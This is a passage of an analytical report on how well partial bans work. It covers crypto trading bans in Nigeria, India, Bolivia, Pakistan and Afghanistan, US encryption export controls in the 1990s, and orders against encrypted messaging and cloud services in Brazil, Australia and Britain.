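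According to De Luna Martinez and Kale, Nigeria also banned P2P crypto trading in 2024, on the grounds that it hides who is trading and exposes people to fraud. Nigeria had first closed the supervised channel and left the informal one open, then reopened the supervised channel and banned the informal one. The SEC told the IMF that it struggles to identify foreign exchanges with Nigerian customers. Some platforms operate from neighbouring countries, and users can hide their location with VPNs. Chainalysis's estimate for July 2024 to June 2025, the first full year after Binance stopped handling naira, was $92.1 billion, 56% higher than the year before. Bitcoin's price rose by about 70% over that year, so the increase may have had little to do with Nigerian policy, but the new ban did not shrink the market.

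It is also unclear whether the platforms had weakened the naira. De Luna Martinez and Kale write that the lack of detailed data makes this hard to establish. People may instead have bought dollar tokens because the naira was falling.

### India's court ruling and the taxes that followed

On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, gave the firms it regulates three months to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies. As in Nigeria, people could still own coins, and the exchanges suffered most. Zebpay, one of the largest, stopped trading that September, and Koinex closed in June 2019. WazirX survived by moving its customers to P2P trading.

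The Internet and Mobile Association of India, a trade body whose members included exchanges, took the RBI to court. On 4 March 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the circular, although it rejected much of the association's case. The judges accepted that the RBI could regulate banks' dealings with crypto even if coins were not legally money, and that it could act before any harm occurred.

The association won on proportionality, the principle that the state may restrict a right only as far as its purpose justifies. The right here was the constitutional freedom to carry on a trade or business. Indian courts ask whether a restriction has a proper purpose, whether it is rationally connected to that purpose, whether a milder measure would achieve it, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the right.

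The judges found that people who bought coins as a hobby had no claim, because the right at issue protects only business. Traders could carry on without banks, for instance by trading directly with each other, but exchanges could not survive without bank accounts. The RBI could not point to any harm that banks had suffered from serving exchanges, even though it had been warning the public about virtual currencies since 2013. It had also told the court that it had not banned virtual currencies, and government committees had produced two draft bills that took opposite approaches.

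Traders could easily avoid the RBI's order, so nearly all the burden fell on the firms that officials could most easily supervise, and this counted against the order in court. But the judgment did not give Indians a right to use cryptocurrency. Parliament could still pass a ban, and the RBI could try again with evidence of harm to banks.

A rough comparison with Pakistan suggests that the ruling made little difference to users. Pakistan's central bank had given banks a similar order in the same month as India's, and no court struck it down. Chainalysis estimated that crypto activity grew by 641% in India and by 711% in Pakistan between July 2020 and June 2021. The two countries differ in many ways, but if such orders had been a serious obstacle to users, the market should have grown faster in India, where the order no longer applied.

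The RBI also kept some influence without a formal rule. In April 2022 the American exchange Coinbase began accepting payments through India's main instant-payment system, but stopped within days. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, later blamed informal pressure from the RBI.

India's government chose to tax crypto. From April 2022 it took 30% of any gain and did not let traders set losses on one coin against profits on another. From July it also required the buyer or the exchange to withhold 1% of the value of most sales as an advance payment of tax. Traders who owed less could claim back the difference, but only after filing a return. Even if prices did not move, a trader who reinvested everything after each sale would have only about half the original money left to trade with after 69 sales (0.99^69 ≈ 0.50), which an active trader might make in a week.

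The Esya Centre, a think tank in New Delhi, estimated that Indian exchanges lost 81% of their trading volume in the three and a half months after the 1% deduction began, and that Indians traded about 3.5 trillion rupees ($42 billion) of crypto on foreign platforms in the year to July 2023, more than 90% of their total. Crypto prices had crashed shortly before the deduction began, which would have cut volume anyway, but a worldwide crash would not by itself make Indians prefer foreign exchanges. This tax on a legal activity seems to have moved more trade away from supervised firms than some bans have.

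In December 2023, India's financial intelligence unit asked the government to block nine foreign exchanges, including Binance, that had not registered with it. Apple and Google removed the exchanges' apps from their Indian stores in January 2024. Binance registered later that year and paid a fine of about $2.25 million.

### Bolivia and Pakistan

Bolivia's ban was older and, on paper, stricter. In May 2014 the central bank prohibited the use of any currency that a government did not issue or control. In December 2020 a new resolution barred financial firms from handling crypto transactions.

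On 25 June 2024 Bolivia's central bank lifted the 2020 ban and allowed people to buy and sell crypto through banks and other authorised electronic channels. It said it wanted to modernise payments and follow the recommendations of FATF's Latin American counterpart, and that crypto was still not legal tender. The country also had a severe shortage of dollars, though the bank did not give this as a reason for the change. Income from natural gas had fallen, and since 2023 many people had been unable to get dollars from their banks at the official rate. Letting them buy dollar-pegged tokens took some pressure off the central bank's reserves.

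By the central bank's count, trade through the authorised channels grew from about $7.6 million a month before the ban ended to $15.6 million a month from July to September 2024. It reached $294 million in the first half of 2025, about six times the $46.5 million counted in the first half of 2024. The end of the ban explains only part of this rise, because Bitcoin's price also rose by about 70% between the middle of 2024 and the middle of 2025, and the dollar became much more expensive on Bolivia's street market.

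Some of the increase was probably existing trade that had become visible. Chainalysis put Bolivia's crypto activity from July 2024 to June 2025 at $14.8 billion, while the central bank counted about $430 million for the same period, or 3% of that. Chainalysis counts transfers on the blockchain, some more than once, whereas the central bank counts payments through domestic firms. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that most of the market remained outside the authorised channels after they opened.

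Pakistan's order to banks remained in force for seven years. In March 2025 the government set up a council to promote crypto, but in May finance officials told a parliamentary committee that crypto was still illegal. In July the president signed an ordinance creating an authority to license exchanges.

### Afghanistan under the Taliban

Before the Taliban took power in August 2021, Afghans received an average of about $68 million a month in crypto, by Chainalysis's estimate, much of it from relatives abroad. Receipts rose to more than $150 million in September, as people tried to get savings out or money in while the banks barely worked. By November they had fallen below $80,000 a month. Afghanistan fell from 20th in Chainalysis's adoption index in 2021 to last in 2022.

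The central bank's formal ban came months later. In August 2022 police in the western Afghan city of Herat, which had a busy crypto trade, closed at least 16 exchanges within a week and arrested 13 people, most of whom were later released on bail. The exchanges were shops where customers brought cash, so the police did not need to trace online payments. Dealers could leave the country, stop trading or risk prison, and there was no independent court to rule against the ban, as India's had.

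Activity began to collapse before these raids, so the ban cannot have caused all of the decline. Fear of the new rulers probably played a large part, but the economy had also collapsed. Foreign governments had cut off aid and frozen the central bank's reserves, many of the educated young people who used crypto had fled, and those who stayed had little money to trade. Chainalysis's method may also miss deals that Afghans settle in cash through informal money dealers. But even if the true figure for late 2021 were a hundred times higher, it would be $8 million a month, 88% below the earlier average.

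### How often bans last

Absolute bans on cryptocurrency have stayed rare while implicit bans, such as orders to banks, have spread, according to counts by the Law Library of Congress. Its *Our New Reports on Regulation of Cryptocurrency Around the World* (2018) introduced a survey of 130 countries that found 8 absolute and 15 implicit bans. By November 2021 the figures were 9 and 42, as ProPakistani reported. About a dozen of the 42 countries with implicit bans belong to one of two currency unions in West and Central Africa. Each union has a single central bank, so there were fewer separate decisions than the count suggests.

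The 2018 list is useful for estimating how often bans end, because the Library compiled it before anyone knew which would last. The eight countries with absolute bans were Algeria, Bolivia, Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Nepal, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. By the end of 2025, Bolivia, Pakistan and the Emirates had begun allowing or licensing crypto businesses. The other five still had bans, and Algeria had made its ban harsher. So three of the eight bans, or 38%, ended within about seven years. With only eight cases, the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

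A ban that stays in force does not necessarily stop much activity. In 2022 Chainalysis ranked Morocco 14th and Nepal 16th for crypto adoption, although both had absolute bans. The index adjusts for income and population, which raises the rank of poorer countries, but an effective ban like Afghanistan's would have kept both far from the top. According to Dawn, FATF warned in 2025 that fully enforcing a ban is difficult and takes many resources, and that countries with bans must still monitor crypto activity. A government that doesn't enforce its ban therefore gets little credit from FATF, which makes licensing more attractive.

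Statistical studies of how such rules affect markets provide less evidence about bank bans than their general conclusions suggest. In *Regulating cryptocurrencies*, Auer and Claessens found that news of stricter limits on crypto's links with regulated finance came with a fall in Bitcoin's price of about 6.4 percentage points over ten days. Only four of the 42 news events in that category concerned banks, while the rest were about taxes, sales of new tokens and applications to list crypto funds. The study covers events in India but none in Nigeria or Bolivia.

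General warnings from governments had no significant effect on the price, which suggests that traders responded to rules that could affect their access to money and ignored disapproval alone.

Werbach and Feinstein asked instead whether trade leaves a country when its government acts on cryptocurrency. They describe their study in The Regulatory Review's *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* They combined dozens of government actions in Japan, China, Russia, South Korea, Britain and the United States with records of individual Bitcoin and Ethereum trades on 56 exchanges. For each action, they compared trading volume on local exchanges with the volume they would normally expect. They found almost no significant change across hundreds of versions of the test.

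A null result can mean that a rule had no effect or that the data were too noisy to show one. In some of their American tests, the range of uncertainty included both a complete halt in trading and a doubling. They warn against reading much into null results and note that a few countries have imposed "hard bans" that did affect trading. Most of the actions they studied were ordinary regulation, such as rules on tax and money laundering, and their data came from exchanges, which would not have recorded a Nigerian buying coins from a neighbour. The study is good evidence that ordinary regulation does not drive traders out of large, rich markets, but weak evidence about bans.

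Dufouleur's study of prices in 22 markets comes closest to testing the effect of orders to banks. In the main model, each additional partial ban widened the gap between the local and dollar prices of Bitcoin by 0.9 percentage points. About 74% of each day's gap carries over to the next day in that model, so the long-run effect is about 3.4 points (0.9 divided by the remaining 26%). An alternative model in the study puts it at 2.1 points. Both estimates are large compared with the median gap of 1.5%, although a few extreme cases raised the average gap to 6.5%.

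The result depends on including the other kinds of crypto rule in the model. When Dufouleur tested partial bans alone, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Countries that restricted banks may also have introduced licensing or securities rules, which tended to narrow price gaps and could have hidden the effect of the bans. If so, the main model is the better guide, but the full database has only 13 bans, so a few countries could largely determine the estimate. Nigeria, Bolivia, Pakistan and Afghanistan are not in the data. Even a reliable estimate would not show how many people stopped trading.

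## Export controls on encryption in the 1990s

Unlike the cryptocurrency bans, which applied mostly to firms that handled money, the United States' encryption controls restricted what American software companies could sell abroad. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, so this was a partial ban. The government began to loosen it in 1996 and dropped most of it in January 2000.

### Why encryption counted as a munition

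For most of the twentieth century the main users of encryption were armies, diplomats and spies. Allied codebreakers read many German and Japanese messages during the Second World War. After the war the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had good reason to want other countries to keep using codes it could break. The US government put encryption on its Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001), courts could not review the decision to list an item, and officials did not have to consider whether foreign firms already sold something similar.

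A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the controls had two purposes. They delayed the spread of strong encryption, and they let the government see and influence what companies were developing, because firms had to submit products for approval before exporting them. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their agencies would eventually be able to read less of the world's communications.

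In 1992 the government agreed a simpler rule for mass-market software with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body. Companies could export programs after a single review if the programs used one of two approved ciphers with a 40-bit key (a string of 40 ones and zeros). The programs also used public-key encryption to agree on that secret key over an open network, and the public keys could be no longer than 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer to give the same security, because an attacker can break one by factoring a large number, which takes far less work than trying every possible key.

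The committee found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The rules made exceptions for banks, which could usually get stronger products, and for the foreign branches of American firms.

### How long a key holds out

If a cipher has no weakness, an attacker has to try keys one by one, and on average finds the right one after trying half of them. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so there are 65,536 (2^16) times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

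In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message from Netscape's online order form, encrypted with a 40-bit key, in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 RSA Data Security, a Californian encryption company that wanted the controls lifted, offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the 40-bit key in three and a half hours (Goldberg, 1997, *Last nail for US crypto export policy*). The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US* reported that he had linked 250 idle workstations, which together tested 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate, he could have tried every 40-bit key in about 11 hours.

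The 56-bit contests used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government had adopted in 1977 and banks still relied on. In 1997 volunteers sharing the work over the internet took 96 days to find a DES key. Another group of volunteers, distributed.net, won the next contest in February 1998. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* gives the group's time as 39 days, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, gives it as 41.

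EFF then built its own machine in less than a year for under $250,000. In July 1998, EFF reported that the machine had found a DES key in 56 hours, testing more than 88 billion keys a second. EFF was lucky to find the key after searching only a quarter of the possibilities, and an average search would have taken almost five days. In January 1999, the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers on the internet together found a key in 22 hours, according to EFF (1999).

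The table shows how long a machine as fast as EFF's would need to try every key.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | 9.4 days |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 1.2 × 10^20 years |

At that speed, a 128-bit key would have held out for billions of times the age of the universe. The export limit was 40 bits, and students could break keys of that length with their university's spare computers. The contests did not show what the NSA could do, but it presumably had better machines than the charity did. In 1977, the American cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had already published a design for a $20 million machine that would break one DES key a day.

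### PGP leaves the country

In June 1991, the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and other files. Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalls sending it to two friends to put online. One posted it to Peacenet, a network used by political activists worldwide. The other posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, and marked it "US only" at Zimmermann's request, but the label could not stop anyone abroad from copying it. By September 1992 a new version was available in ten foreign languages. It used IDEA, a 128-bit cipher that researchers had developed in Switzerland, so export controls had never covered its invention.

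The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of exporting a munition without a licence. Officials detained and questioned him at an airport near Washington in November 1994 as he returned from a speaking tour, according to his court declaration, which EFF published. In January 1996 the prosecutors wrote to his lawyer, Philip Dubois, that they would not charge him. They gave no reason in the letter, which Dubois made public. One of the prosecutors, William Keane, warned people not to conclude that "the Internet is now free for export", according to newspaper reports that McCullagh (1996) collected in *Zimmermann case is dropped*.

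Zimmermann believes the investigation made PGP more popular. That is plausible, since it brought the program years of publicity. But a free program with no real rival would probably have spread anyway.

The controls also did not ban the export of printed books, even those containing source code, the text that programmers write and a computer can turn into a working program. The State Department allowed Philip Karn, an American engineer, to export a book that contained the source code of several ciphers, but refused permission for a diskette with the same code. In 1997 activists legally exported a new version of PGP by buying its source code in print, taking it to Norway and scanning it back into a computer. The printed code filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*.

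The government had no realistic way to keep PGP in the country once it was on the internet. But PGP was awkward to use, and most people went on sending email without encryption.

### The Clipper chip and spare keys

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to give people strong encryption without shutting out the police. The NSA had designed a telephone chip called Clipper that encrypted calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had its own built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of it, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call, the phone sent out the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's built-in key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get the two halves from the agencies, combine them to decrypt the call's key, and listen in.

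The Clipper standard that the government adopted in 1994 was voluntary, although *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* (2025), a German paper on police interception, describes it as a planned legal requirement for all devices. The government hoped that its own purchases would create a market, but few private buyers wanted a phone whose keys the government held, and foreign buyers had even less reason to choose one. Leading computer scientists criticised the plan. The NSA kept the cipher secret, so outsiders could not check it properly. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the escrow system. The receiving chip checked the escrow data with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random data until some passed the check. The call would then have strong encryption, but the police would get a useless key.

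The German paper suggests that the government dropped Clipper partly because much of the world's traffic had moved to the internet, where most of it was unencrypted. That may have made Clipper less urgent, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because officials spent several more years trying to get spare keys by other means. Governments still seek access to encrypted messages, now mainly through orders to messaging and cloud firms.

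After Clipper, the administration used export permission to bargain for key recovery, a form of encryption that lets someone other than the user retrieve the key. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery products. The official notice in the Federal Register, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), describes this as a transition to a worldwide system for managing keys. The Independent reported that most computer companies had rejected the demand, but *Influencing Software Usage* (1998) lists Netscape among companies that had agreed to key recovery to get licences. The promise required little of them at first because they had two years to develop the products, and the government dropped the condition in 1998 before that time was up.

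### Source code in court

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he would need a licence to publish it, and in 1995 he sued. The main legal question was whether source code is speech, which the First Amendment of the US Constitution protects. If it is, a rule that requires permission to publish it is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow.

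A federal court in California agreed with Bernstein in 1996, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so a system for licensing it needed the safeguards required for speech: firm deadlines, a quick route to a judge, and a government that bears the burden of proof. The export rules had none of these. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool, which most people use to protect their messages rather than to express anything.

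In September 1999 the court withdrew the judgment so that a larger panel could rehear the case. After the government issued new rules in January 2000, the case went back to the original three judges. In February the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code online.

Other courts were divided on the constitutional question. A court in Washington rejected Karn's free-speech claim in 1996, and a court in Ohio rejected a similar claim by Peter Junger, a law professor, in 1998. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed the Ohio decision and held that source code was protected speech. It said national security might still justify controls if the government showed that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them. No American court ended the encryption controls, whereas India's Supreme Court struck down the order that cut crypto exchanges off from banks.

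### How the controls came off

The government loosened the rules in several steps, which the Congressional Research Service describes in detail.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | President Clinton moves commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Companies can export 56-bit products if they promise to develop key recovery within two years. |
| May 1997 | Companies can export products of any strength that they designed for financial transactions, after one review. |
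| 1998 | Companies can export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. Insurers, health firms and many online merchants can buy stronger ones. |
| January 2000 | After one technical review, companies can export products of any key length to private users everywhere except seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism. Governments can buy ordinary retail products too. |
| October 2000 | The Commerce Department simplifies exports further to 23 countries, including all members of the European Union. |

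The 1996 transfer of encryption exports to the Commerce Department mattered less than it seems. The department normally had to consider whether a product was already on sale abroad, but Clinton's order exempted encryption from that rule and gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy. The government went further in September 1998, when it allowed free export of 56-bit products, two months after EFF, a charity, had broken a 56-bit key with its own machine. The January 2000 rules reversed most of the ban but kept a review and some reporting.

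Companies had argued for years that foreign rivals were filling the gap left by export controls. The best-known evidence is a George Washington University survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), in which Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them, or about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average.

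Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research. A count of products also does not show how many people used them, and the team found most of the new ones through web searches, so some may have existed earlier. Still, the report's examples are hard to dismiss. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, won half of the European market for internet banking software because it offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Encryption made up no more than a tenth of its revenue, so American firms had lost sales of other software too because of the controls. Baltimore Technologies, a company based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that added 128-bit encryption to the weak browsers that American companies exported.

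Nobody knows the total loss. The National Research Council thought one could argue that the market was as small as the few hundred million dollars a year spent on dedicated security products, or as large as the value of all software and hardware that might include encryption.

Industry also won over much of Congress. By 1999, 258 of the House's 435 members had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls, but two committees produced much stricter versions and the full House never voted on the bill. The administration opposed it, then removed most of the reason to pass it by relaxing the rules itself that September.

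Online commerce probably did most to change the politics. When armies and banks were the main users of encryption, the government could license them one at a time. By 1998 any shop that took card payments over the internet needed it, and so did the shop's customers. The list of exceptions had grown to include banks, insurers, health firms and merchants, and officials would have had to keep extending it. The administration also planned an FBI centre to help the police deal with encrypted data, which suggests it had begun to look for other ways to get access to it.

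Pressure from Europe eventually helped loosen US controls. The European Union abolished its internal export controls on encryption in 2000, and the Clinton administration later lifted US controls on exports to EU countries, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019). American firms would otherwise have faced more paperwork than their rivals when selling in Europe.

The court cases probably had a smaller influence. The government began relaxing the controls in 1996, before any appeals court had ruled, and its only appeals loss before January 2000 was a Ninth Circuit ruling that the court withdrew. But the government could have lost again at the rehearing, and the new rules made that much less likely by letting people publish source code far more freely.

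### France's permits

France went further than the United States by restricting encryption at home. For decades the law treated encryption equipment as war material. A 1990 law eased this slightly, but anyone who wanted to encrypt messages for secrecy still needed permission from the prime minister's office. French citizens could not legally use PGP without permission, even though it was free and easy to download.

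A 1996 French law let people use encryption without permission if they deposited their keys with an approved third party. In 1998 the government exempted products with keys of up to 40 bits. Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced a change of policy in January 1999, and decrees that March lifted most restrictions on using keys of up to 128 bits. A 2004 law on the digital economy removed the remaining restrictions on using encryption, although suppliers still had to declare many products to the authorities.

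The French rule was harder to enforce than the American one because it applied to individual users. Jospin's government said the change was needed to protect communications and build trust in online commerce.

### What the controls achieved

Many writers consider the American controls an outright failure. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI models, says they failed because knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source software, and because industry objected. Wolfe, in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, called the controls futile while they were still in force. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the 1999 survey and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. They write that the earlier survey had shown the controls did nothing to reduce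 the worldwide availability of encryption.

The survey could not have shown that, because nobody knows how many foreign products there would have been without the controls. There might have been fewer, since companies such as Brokat grew by selling what American firms could not. Availability is also a poor measure of use. A determined person in 1995 could download PGP, but most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, operating system or office software. A few American companies made most of these, so restricting their exports could limit the encryption that most people abroad used.

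The National Research Council's committee concluded in 1996 that the controls had done much to slow the use of encryption abroad. American products made up more than half of world sales in information technology, and very few foreign companies had built encryption into general-purpose software. Large firms rarely adopted encryption programs from the internet, which were less convenient and had no established company supporting them. The U.S. Department of Commerce, which still had controls to defend, similarly argued in 2001 that they could be very effective because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption.

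The committee cautioned that few people used encryption in the United States either, where the law did not restrict it, so much of the low use abroad may have come from a lack of interest. But the comparison is imperfect because the controls also weakened products at home. Developing and supporting two versions of a program was expensive, and companies made about half of their sales abroad, so many sold only the weaker version. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops, but far more Americans downloaded the free version, which had to meet the export limit. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows with 40-bit encryption by default, and many buyers never replaced it. The FBI told the committee that the controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption products inside the United States.

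How far the controls succeeded therefore depends on whose messages the government wanted to read. They could do little about major foreign powers, which built their own ciphers, or careful criminals with a copy of PGP. They probably kept much ordinary business and personal traffic easy to read for most of the 1990s, which was of some use to an agency that collects messages in bulk. The officials who spoke to the committee had expected only a delay, and they got one of about eight years from the 1992 agreement. But the traffic was also easier for anyone else to read. The committee heard that intruders broke into a multinational company's offices in China and apparently copied documents and computer files. Export rules had made it difficult to install file encryption there.

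Some of the damage lasted long after the rules ended. Many browsers and websites kept export-strength encryption as an option so they could work with older software, and programmers copied the settings into new versions. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of a connection, such as a public Wi-Fi network, could alter a browser's opening message so that it asked the website for export-strength encryption. Many websites still supported it and replied with a 512-bit public key, which several major browsers accepted because of a bug.

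The attacker then had to factor the 512-bit number. In 1999 this took a team several months, about 300 computers and a Cray supercomputer. In 2015 researchers did it in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. Many websites used the same weak key for every visitor until the server restarted, so an attacker could break the key once and read many connections. The vulnerable sites included the NSA's public website.

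Two months later another group of researchers described Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Browser makers responded by rejecting such short keys, 15 years after American companies had won the right to export longer ones.

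## Orders against encrypted services in Brazil, Australia and the United Kingdom

In the 1990s, people who wanted to encrypt their messages had to find and install a program such as PGP. In April 2016, WhatsApp, the messaging app owned by the company now called Meta, turned on end-to-end encryption for all of its roughly one billion users, who did not have to choose it or know what it was. Export controls could not stop encryption that reached people this way, but a government that wanted to read messages could now send an order to a large company.

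### Why police want access

In April 2024 Europe's police chiefs issued a joint declaration against the spread of end-to-end encryption. They wanted companies to remain able to hand over a suspect's data when police have legal authority, and to look for illegal material on their own services. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2023 that reports from technology companies, which depend on companies being able to find such material, led to about 800 arrests a month and helped protect up to 1,200 children.

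The NSPCC, a British children's charity, has criticised Apple in particular. It counted 337 child abuse image offences involving Apple's services in police records for England and Wales in the year to March 2023. Apple reported only 267 suspected cases worldwide in 2023. Apple held the keys to most customers' stored photos at the time, so encryption cannot explain why it reported so few.

The orders in Brazil and the United Kingdom concern access for investigators rather than scanning. The British government defends such access by arguing that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or post, and that the "online world is no different" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

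### Brazil's WhatsApp blocks

Brazilian judges investigating crimes ordered WhatsApp to hand over users' data, and when it did not, four of them ordered phone and internet companies to block the app nationwide.

| Order | Intended length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015, Piauí | Until WhatsApp complied | Never took effect, because a higher court overturned it |
| December 2015, São Paulo state | 48 hours | About 12 hours |
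| May 2016, Sergipe | 72 hours | About 24 hours |
| July 2016, Rio de Janeiro state | Until WhatsApp complied | A few hours |

The May 2016 order came from Marcel Montalvão, a judge in the small city of Lagarto who was handling a case on organised crime and drug trafficking. WhatsApp replied that it did not store messages and that end-to-end encryption protected their content, according to The Rio Times. Montalvão relied on Brazil's 2014 internet law, which lets courts suspend some activities of companies that break its rules on data. Two months earlier, he had also ordered the arrest of a Facebook executive, whom a higher court freed the next day.

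The blocks sent some users to rival apps such as Telegram, which said that more than 1.5 million Brazilians signed up during the December 2015 block. A political party told the Supreme Court that WhatsApp reached nearly half of Brazil's 206 million people, so the new accounts equalled about 1.5% of WhatsApp's users. Many of the new Telegram users probably kept WhatsApp and went back to it the next day. Telegram's ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted, so some of these users had moved to a service that could technically read their messages.

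Higher courts lifted the blocks mainly because they harmed people unconnected to the investigations. In December 2015 an appeal judge in São Paulo thought a larger fine would press the company more effectively. In May 2016 the Sergipe court cited the risk of social chaos, according to the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADPF 403*, a document from the later Supreme Court case.

The July 2016 block of WhatsApp reached the Supreme Court's president, Ricardo Lewandowski, who suspended it the same day. In his decision, which the court published in full, he found that such a broad block appeared to violate the constitutional freedom of expression and communication and was disproportionate. The judge who ordered the block had noted that 76% of Brazil's mobile subscribers regularly used WhatsApp. Lewandowski added that even courts used the app to notify people of their decisions. He left the question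 of whether WhatsApp had to disclose messages to the full trial because he considered it highly technical.

That trial began in May 2020. Justices Edson Fachin and Rosa Weber voted against interpreting the internet law as authority to force companies to weaken end-to-end encryption. Justice Alexandre de Moraes then asked for more time, which suspended the case. When it resumed in April 2024, Brazilian newspapers reported that Moraes had also voted against blocking WhatsApp. Nearly eight years after the last block, the app still relied on Lewandowski's provisional order for protection.

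The association of Brazilian judges opposed a general rule against blocks, arguing in a filing that it would limit courts in criminal cases (AMB, 2018). The association quoted the attorney general's office, which had objected that such a rule would stop judges from weighing the facts of each case and would favour one company.

On 30 August 2024, Justice Moraes of the Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block the social network X, formerly Twitter, because it had reinstated accounts that courts had ordered it to block and would not name a legal representative in Brazil. A panel of five justices upheld the block unanimously and supported fines of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for people who used a VPN to reach X, according to Congresso em Foco. X complied, and the court lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days. X could do so without redesigning its service. A longer block of WhatsApp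 might have cut off its users without producing any evidence, because WhatsApp could not read the messages it was asked to hand over.

### Australia's assistance law

Australia's parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act in December 2018. The Act lets police and intelligence agencies ask for help from almost any company that provides communications services, software or devices used in the country. It created three instruments:

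- A technical assistance request is voluntary.
- A technical assistance notice makes a company give help that it is already able to give.
- A technical capability notice makes a company build a new way to help. The attorney-general issues it, with the agreement of the communications minister.

A company that disobeys a notice can face a fine of about A$10 million, and people who reveal a request or notice without permission can go to prison. Agencies still need a warrant to read private messages.

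The Act bars agencies from making a company build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or leave one unrepaired. A systemic weakness is one that affects "a whole class of technology". A weakness that a company introduces selectively into a device or service connected with a particular person does not count, unless it would be likely to endanger the security of anyone else's information. The Act also treats a new ability to decrypt messages as a systemic weakness.

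Suppose police ask a messaging company to send one suspect's phone a doctored update that copies messages after the phone has decrypted them. The encryption itself would still work, and this looks like a selective weakness, which the law permits. But the company would have to build a system for sending secretly altered software to chosen phones. Anyone who stole or misused that system could target other people, which might make the weakness systemic. The Act does not define "class of technology", so companies and agencies can reasonably disagree about such cases.

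James Renwick, then Australia's independent reviewer of national security laws, reported in 2020 that agencies had made voluntary requests but had not yet issued a compulsory notice. Police made 7 voluntary requests in the first seven months of the powers and 11 in the following year, according to the Home Affairs department's annual reports. Renwick thought the powers were necessary but recommended that an independent tribunal, with technical advice, approve compulsory notices. He also wanted clearer definitions of the prohibited weaknesses.

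The low numbers could mean that companies cooperated willingly, perhaps because they knew an agency could follow a request with an order. They could also mean that the ban on systemic weaknesses ruled out what agencies most wanted. The law had evidently not given the intelligence agency ASIO all the access it wanted, since its head, Mike Burgess, was still publicly urging technology companies in 2024 to give access to encrypted chats.

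### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's technical capability notice, a power under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, can go further than the Australian power of the same name. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that the notice obliges a company to develop and maintain the ability to help when police or spies obtain a warrant, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The required help can include removing encryption the company has applied. The company must keep the notice secret unless the Home Secretary permits disclosure. It can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

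The order to Apple concerned iCloud, where many iPhone owners store photos, files and phone backups. By default, Apple keeps the encryption keys in its data centres and can decrypt this data for the police. Since early 2023, British customers had been able to turn on Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys for most data only on the customer's devices. When this is on, Apple still holds the keys for mail, contacts and calendars.

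Apple's iMessage uses end-to-end encryption, but a standard iCloud backup can contain the key to the messages, in which case Apple can decrypt them too. Advanced Data Protection prevents this.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office had ordered Apple to ensure it could provide access to data protected in this way anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain later that month and challenged the order at the tribunal. The campaign group Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals brought their own challenge.

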